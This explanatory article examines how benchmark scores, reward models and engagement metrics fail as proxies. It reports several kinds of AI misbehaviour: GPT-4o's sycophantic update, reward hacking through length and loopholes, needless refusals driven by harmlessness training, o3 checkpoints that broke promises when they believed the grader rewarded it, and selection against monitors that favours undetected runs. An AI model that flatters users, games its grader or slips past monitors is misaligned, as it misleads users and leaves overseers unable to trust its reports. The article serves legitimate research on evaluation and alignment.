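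A model should answer when its probability of being right exceeds a set threshold, just as a search system should return a document when its probability of being relevant exceeds one. Accuracy and recall both set the penalty for a mistake to zero, whether the mistake is a wrong answer or an irrelevant document. The TREC filtering score gave 3 points for a relevant article and took away 2 for an irrelevant one, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.4.

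The table applies several targets to OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, giving each model's total for 100 questions.

| Target t | Penalty per wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses.) Neither model's prompt stated these penalties, and both models might have abstained more if it had.

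Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, and that developers should apply it to the benchmarks they already care about instead of creating separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, the size of the penalty determines whether a model scores better by often declining to answer or by guessing. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do well at every level.

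The 2026 paper calls questions with a stated scoring rule "open rubric" questions. It acknowledges that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so a model could do well on these tests and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request. The scoring also treats all errors alike, although getting an elevator's capacity wrong is more dangerous than getting an acronym's expansion wrong.

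### How the scoring rule affects a repair

Developers who judge methods by accuracy can reject one that reduces hallucinations. To test this, Kalai and colleagues used a simple consistency check on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
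|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for all four models but also removed some correct ones. In all four cases, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, while one who penalised wrong answers would have adopted it.

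Kalai and colleagues add that, with an open rubric, the check produced a gain of 1 or 2 points even when wrong answers carried no penalty. For that case, however, they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The gain therefore comes from a second attempt at the question, and abstaining still lowers accuracy.

### Whether models can tell when to abstain

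*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that better scoring can fix hallucination. It argues that a language model cannot detect when its statements lack support. The model can learn to produce "I don't know" in contexts similar to those where the phrase appears in its training data, but it cannot tell when it should abstain.

GPT-5-mini's results count against the strong form of this claim, because the questions it declined were much harder for it than the ones it answered. How the model learned to recognise the harder questions matters little to a user. An experiment on stated penalties supports a weaker reading of the reply, that changing a benchmark does not by itself change a model.

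In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost every question however high the penalty went. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

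Wang and colleagues also had each model state its confidence, then used software to decide whether to answer by comparing that confidence with the threshold. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in the comparison improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not acted on. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. Many were far too confident. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 50 percentage points.

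Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, including several small ones tested by Wang and colleagues. Their results agree, however, when the penalty for wrong answers is high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models on SimpleQA scored below zero without the consistency check.

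Training can make a model more responsive to the confidence target in its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained single models to follow whatever target the prompt stated. Other researchers had earlier trained a model with the same penalty for wrong answers, t/(1 − t) for a target t, but that model behaved the same way at every target.

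He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine step in the training method. The method samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the step leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the step again produces 1 and −1. The size of the penalty can make a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

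They therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The model then faced very large penalties at high targets, which made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those targets. This scaling does not change the threshold for answering, because it multiplies the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention by the same positive number.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. It did worst on a version of SimpleQA where it knew fewer than 5% of the answers, missing the accuracy targets by an average of 38 percentage points. A suitable reward can make a model more careful, but the model may remain badly overconfident on subjects it knows little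 about.

### Benchmarks that now count wrong answers

Some widely used evaluations have begun to penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. At launch, only three frontier models scored above zero.

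Grok 4 and GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, had the best accuracy at 39%. GPT-5 answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly and abstained on the rest, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Subtracting that from its accuracy gives an index of about −10. Grok 4 answered 64% of its remaining questions wrongly, which gives an index of about zero. The Decoder reports that Claude 4.1 Opus led the index, with an accuracy of 36%, because it guessed less.

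A penalty for wrong answers does not guarantee that the top-scoring model will avoid guessing. Gemini 3 Pro answered more factual questions correctly than earlier models, but when it did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an index weighs right and wrong answers equally, a model can offset many wrong guesses with enough correct answers.

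Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings to penalise wrong answers, and at least one now does. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 receives 6.5 points from these two parts. If it guesses on ten of the abstentions, those points fall to 6.3 if five guesses are right, but rise to 6.6 if seven are. The ranking thus discourages weak guesses, although it gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also includes AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality.

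### One success among many attempts

Programming tests often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Like recall, it cannot fall when a system adds more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

which is 0.10 for one attempt, 0.65 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. The nine failures that accompany a single success among ten attempts do not affect the score.

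Ignoring failed attempts makes sense when software can run every attempt against reliable tests and keep one that passes. Pass@k then plays the same role as recall in the first pass of a two-pass search. If a person receives one answer and cannot check it, the chance that it is correct is the model's ordinary success rate, 10% in this example, however high pass@50 is.

The opposite measure requires every attempt to be correct. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has only a 37% chance of answering it correctly a hundred times in a row, although its pass@100 on that question would be almost exactly 1.

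### Long summaries and rubrics that only add points

Researchers who study automatic summaries have met the same problem. ROUGE, a family of scores Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, compares an automatic summary with one written by a person. Its recall version measures the share of the human summary's words or phrases that appear in the automatic one. Adding text never lowers this share, so copying out the whole article scores very well.

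A 100-word summary might contain 60 of the 100 words in a human-written summary, while the full 1,000-word article might contain 90 of them. ROUGE recall is then 0.60 for the summary and 0.90 for the article. The organisers of the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of shared tests run by NIST, prevented longer texts from gaining this advantage by limiting length. In 2004 they cut off one type of summary at 665 bytes, or roughly 100 words. Later researchers who wanted to compare summaries of different lengths used F1, which in this example is 0.60 for the summary and 0.16 for the article.

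A length limit, like a fixed k in retrieval, stops a system from scoring well by including everything. But a false sentence within the limit lowers the score only by taking up space that a correct one could have used.

Rubrics can cause the same problem in the scoring of longer answers. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a grader, usually another language model, awards points for each item. If the rubric never deducts points, an extra claim can raise the score but not lower it, so a model trained on the rubric has reason to include every claim that might match an item, however small the chance. A rubric can avoid this by deducting points for false or harmful statements, if the grader can recognise them.

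Long answers can also gain unearned points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward favours long, confident answers over accurate ones, training will push a model toward detailed fabrications. Such a reward fails to penalise wrong answers and also raises the score for length itself. The paper presents this as an argument, not an experimental result. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers to mathematical problems as correct.

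Changing the rubric's wording may help a little. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied graders that pass an agent for describing its work fluently even though the task failed. They used software to revise a rubric repeatedly, using runs with known outcomes. On simulated customer-service tasks, the share of failed runs that the grader passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a fall of one third, or three runs, though they describe it as roughly half as many. They did not test whether longer answers contain more false claims.

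### Scores that reward saying too little

Penalising only false statements causes the opposite problem by rewarding answers that say little. One way to check a long answer is to split it into separate claims and measure the share that a reliable source supports, which is called factual precision. Like precision in retrieval, it is highest when a system returns only the claims most likely to be correct, so a biography that consists of one supported fact scores 1.0.

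"Long-form factuality in large language models", the 2024 paper that introduced the LongFact test of long answers, therefore proposed a score called F1@K. It combines factual precision with a form of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the number of facts a user would want. The table shows four hypothetical biographies with K set to 20.

| True claims | False claims | Factual precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@K |
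|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Precision is highest for the single-fact biography and recall is the same for the last two, while F1@K gives the second biography the highest score. Somebody has to choose K, as with β for a search system. If K were 1, the biography with the single safe fact would score highest again.

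Hallucination rates have a similar weakness. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, so a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. One version of the results listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. That does not show that the model knows much, and its name indicates that it has only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

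He et al. compared their method with one that trains models to state a numerical confidence. They measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell short of each target, and noted that a model can improve on this measure just by abstaining. They therefore also reported a score that gives credit for correct answers. Pooled over all questions, their 4-billion-parameter model had a smaller shortfall than the comparison model (0.013 against 0.090) but a lower overall score (0.214 against 0.235). The 30-billion-parameter version did better on both.

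Safety training can produce needless refusals for the same reason. A model rewarded only for harmlessness can get the highest score by refusing every request, since it then never gives harmful help. In a 2022 paper on training assistants with written principles, Anthropic reported that its earlier assistants were often evasive because human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. XSTest, a set of prompts published in 2023, checks for needless refusals with safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. It pairs them with unsafe questions so that a model cannot pass by answering everything.

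The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting unwarranted answers, avoidable refusals and coverage (the share of questions that the model answers) together. If only the error rate among answered questions were reported, readers could not tell whether a model had improved by declining most questions.

### A legal model that stopped answering

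A model can also learn to stop answering from a reward that has no term for abstention. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately poor reward that measured only how much a reply looked like legal writing. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and did not depend on whether the reply was correct or contained an answer.

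The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, on subjects such as hearsay and consumer contracts. Sahoo and Shenk trained on 476 questions and tested on 320 others. They prompted the model to read a scenario, answer the question and finish with a line stating "Yes" or "No".

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
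| Replies with a proper answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and to zero on nine of them. The loss came from missing answers, since the model was right about as often as before when it did answer. That comparison is weak, because only about 35 replies contained an answer. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five.

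Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and present a proof that avoiding an answer is the best policy under their reward. But the proof shows only that answering makes no difference to the reward, because it assumes that the model can write equally long and citation-filled text with or without an answer line. A reply without an answer earns a higher reward only when compared with a shorter reply, and the difference is due to length.

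The experiment's settings also encouraged replies with no final answer. The reward kept rising with length until about 308 words, but the software cut off every reply at 256 tokens, too few to hold that many words. Replies grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in its second half. When the model used all 256 tokens on legal prose, the reply was cut off before the answer line, which the prompt had placed at the end.

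It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or reached the length limit before it could answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that running the trained model with a higher limit would do so. They also trained only one model, once. In either case, two faults in the reward acted together. It gave credit for length, which nobody wanted for its own sake, and no penalty for leaving the question unanswered.

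Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking the model to give its answer first and capping the reward for length below the token limit. They also suggest rewarding correct answers, but the reward would have to be large. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their formula, while the model's replies late in training averaged about 1.0. A correct one-line answer would therefore need more than 2 extra points to compete with a page of legal prose that never reached a conclusion.

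## Reward models and engagement signals as proxies

Recall and accuracy do not measure certain harms, but some other proxies rise as those harms increase. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers, may score flattery higher than good advice. An engagement metric may rank a post that makes people angry above one they would rather have seen.

### How a reward model works

People can often tell which of two answers is better, even when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. To build a reward model, developers collect many such comparisons and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They usually assume that the difference in scores sets the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

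P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With a 2-point lead, this rises to 88%. After training, the model can score answers that nobody has rated.

Developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this training:

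Objective = average reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on ordinary answers, while strong optimisation produces unusual ones. Wang and colleagues argue that superficial features in those answers then dominate the score.

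### Measuring overoptimisation

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to rate answers at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

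The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score starts at zero, α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly they fade. By these formulas, best-of-n selection peaks at half the distance at which the gains have disappeared. Reinforcement learning peaks at about 37% of that distance, so its decline takes up more of it.

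Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the gold scores for samples of up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n selection did for the same gain, so KL divergence, which measures that distance, is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimise. At equal proxy scores their results looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

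Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

The benign random errors described earlier would have slowed the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

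The experiment uses the gold model as a stand-in for people, so it cannot measure how far human ratings differ from what people want. The proxies also resembled the gold model in design and may have shared some of its errors.

Some later methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A correction for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

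### When choosing from more answers makes them worse

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers a model with three possible outputs for a prompt. True quality here is the probability that the output is acceptable.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Loophole | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

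The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. The loophole output scores 1.0 on that feature, and the other two score 0.2 and 0.3.

On the model's ordinary outputs, the proxy correlates strongly with true quality (0.88). A developer who read 30 outputs would have a 55% chance of never seeing the loophole.

Best-of-n selection picks the loophole whenever it appears among the n samples. It picks the fair output only when all n samples are fair. The expected quality is therefore

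0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ

| Samples (n) | Chance of picking the loophole | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Correlation among selected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.87 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 | −1.00 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, but quality peaks at n = 4. By then the chance of picking the fair output has fallen from 49% to 6%, so further samples mostly add chances to find the loophole. From n = 19 onwards, selection does worse than taking a single output at random.

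The result depends on a difference of 0.02 in proxy reward. If the loophole had scored 0.61, just below the good output, more samples would have kept improving quality toward 0.9. A reward model can therefore contain large errors and still be safe to optimise, as long as no bad output scores above the best output. Developers rarely know whether this condition holds, because the outputs that would violate it are too rare to appear in ordinary checks.

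### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually indicates a real fault, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

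OpenAI wrote in its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can rate a flattering reply immediately, but the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions.

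Those reactions were a weak check on the new reward because both the reward and OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model scores better on both. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but their doubts were qualitative.

OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

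### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media platforms usually rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and staying on a post for two minutes. Platforms can record these actions for every user, whereas few users state what they want to see.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement and user satisfaction agree in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, for each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every post, in random order.

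The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations, between the engagement-ranked posts and the most recent ones, as Milli and colleagues reported them in the 2023 preprint.

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
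| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| The same, for political posts only | −0.18 |

Engagement was a weak but usable guide to what people wanted overall. For political posts it was misleading, since users said they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so a company that looked only at usage would have considered it a success.

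Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's posts by that user's stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and optimising them could leave people hearing mostly from their own side. The evidence is limited, because the re-ranking used only about 20 posts per user and the study covered a single point in time. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

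*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. When the same user shared news from both higher- and lower-quality sources, the lower-quality sources drew more engagement. Because the comparison is within each user, popular accounts sharing lower-quality news cannot explain the difference.

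Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in posts with the values 715 American users of X said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.15. In a second study, the correlation for promoted values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch may not affect everyone.

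Replies may explain part of the mismatch, because people often reply to posts to argue with them. Democrats' own values had a correlation of 0.25 with the values in posts they liked, but −0.07 with those in posts they replied to. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the ranking still works that way, users who reply angrily to a post are shown more posts like it. However, replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events, which would be about 65 of the 961 that Epstein and colleagues analysed. They did not test whether replies cause the mismatch.

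### Models that side with their grader

In the three-output example, the proxy always favours the same spurious feature. A capable language model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing that. This strategy is hard to detect because the model behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs so that its grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred different behaviour. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

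They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise the situation as a test.

The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
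|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was less honest than the early one in some conditions, but it kept its promise more often when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Training had made its honesty depend far more on what it believed the grader wanted.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests involving trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the size of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a disagreement between users and developers, with no grader involved, behaviour changed relatively little during training. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become easier to influence.

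They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b whose training had rewarded cheating on tests. When the models believed that the grader preferred one behaviour over another, the original model's behaviour shifted by 33 points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so these results do not describe the model OpenAI released. Developers can often stop a model from relying on a spurious feature by adding training examples in which that feature leads to a low score, but the results suggest this works less well on a model that follows the grader. Such a model will do well on those examples too, so the added training does not push it to change.

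### Safeguards and their limits

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In Gans's example, training with a penalty strength of λ = 0.5 gives an average quality of 0.76, slightly better than the original 0.74. Lowering λ to 0.05 raises quality to 0.86, but lowering it further to 0.005 reduces quality to 0.55. The penalty can prevent this loss of quality, but developers need some measure of true quality to choose its strength.

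Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Early stopping has the same weakness as the penalty, because the proxy score keeps rising past the point where a developer should stop.

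In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed proxies that correlate with true quality under a reference model but lose that correlation under optimisation. They proposed using the chi-squared divergence as the penalty instead of the KL divergence. This may target loopholes better because the chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a rare output becomes common. In Gans's example, going from n = 4 to n = 100 multiplies the KL divergence by about 6.5 and the chi-squared divergence by about 44. However, the penalty discourages a rare excellent output as strongly as a rare loophole. Jarmak adds that the analysis does not establish a benefit for software agents in actual use.

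Developers can also combine several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This helps if the models make different mistakes. If they learned from similar comparisons, they may all favour long or flattering answers, and averaging won't remove that shared error. Jarmak makes the same point about panels of language models that judge an agent's work, and notes that an average is also a score to optimise. For harms that nobody would accept in exchange for other gains, Jarmak suggests a veto, though an unreliable veto will reject good work.

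Collecting new human comparisons during training helps in another way, because the reward model then learns from the unusual answers that optimisation has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by

β × d × log k

The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds. New comparisons would not reduce the errors that α reflects, which are present from the start. They also cannot correct the raters' own preferences, such as when users give flattery a thumbs-up.

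All these methods work better if developers check whether the proxy still agrees with an independent judgement. Jarmak recommends keeping a fixed set of tasks, producing new outputs for each release and having experts judge them. The outputs have to be new because the quality and proxy reward of the original ones don't change. In Gans's example, rescoring the original outputs would always give a correlation of 0.88, but among the selected outputs the correlation is negative by n = 10, when average quality is still above its starting level.

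A falling correlation is therefore a useful early warning, but it does not prove that quality has fallen. At n = 4, the correlation had already dropped to 0.26 while quality was at its peak, so developers also need to track average quality.

The independent judgement also has to be kept out of the optimisation. If a company reruns a coding agent until a monitor finds nothing suspicious, it is doing best-of-n selection against the monitor, as Jarmak points out. This favours runs that the monitor fails to catch.

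### Why a missing penalty repairs only one fault

Like recall, these proxies are reasonable guides among ordinary outputs but can become poor ones under strong optimisation. A developer who watches only the proxy gets no warning, because the score holds steady or improves while the target gets worse. Limiting the optimiser helps in each case, whether by capping the number of documents or by keeping a model close to its reference.

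They differ in how the score responds to the harm and in what would repair it.

| Proxy | Effect of more harm on the score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | None, however many irrelevant documents a system returns | Add a penalty for irrelevant documents |
| Accuracy | None when wrong answers replace abstentions | Add a penalty for wrong answers |
| Reward model | Can rise with length or flattery | Correct what the model has learned to reward |
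| Engagement | Can rise with anger and arguments | Change the signals or their weights |

Gao and colleagues reduced overoptimisation by training the reward model on more comparisons. By contrast, more relevance labels make an estimate of recall more accurate, but recall still does not account for irrelevant documents.

The formula for recall also makes it easy to predict the worst behaviour that optimising for recall can produce. A learned reward model has no short formula, so its developers may discover a loophole only after a system optimised against the model has exploited it.

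Adding a penalty fixes recall because recall already rewards the right thing, but it may not remove a bad incentive from a reward model. In Gans's example, if the developer added a penalty for rudeness and none of the three outputs was rude, the output that exploits the loophole would still get the highest reward.

A penalty can work if it targets the feature that the proxy wrongly rewards. In the example, subtracting as little as 0.03 times the spurious feature would rank the good output first. But the developer would have to identify that feature, and a learned reward model may favour many such features at once. That may be why correcting for length, a known feature, did not eliminate overoptimisation in the 2024 experiments.

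OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update did not check for sycophancy, and one of the training rewards, based on users' thumbs-up ratings, could favour it. A new test can catch a sycophantic model before release, but training will keep rewarding agreeable replies unless OpenAI also changes how it uses those ratings.
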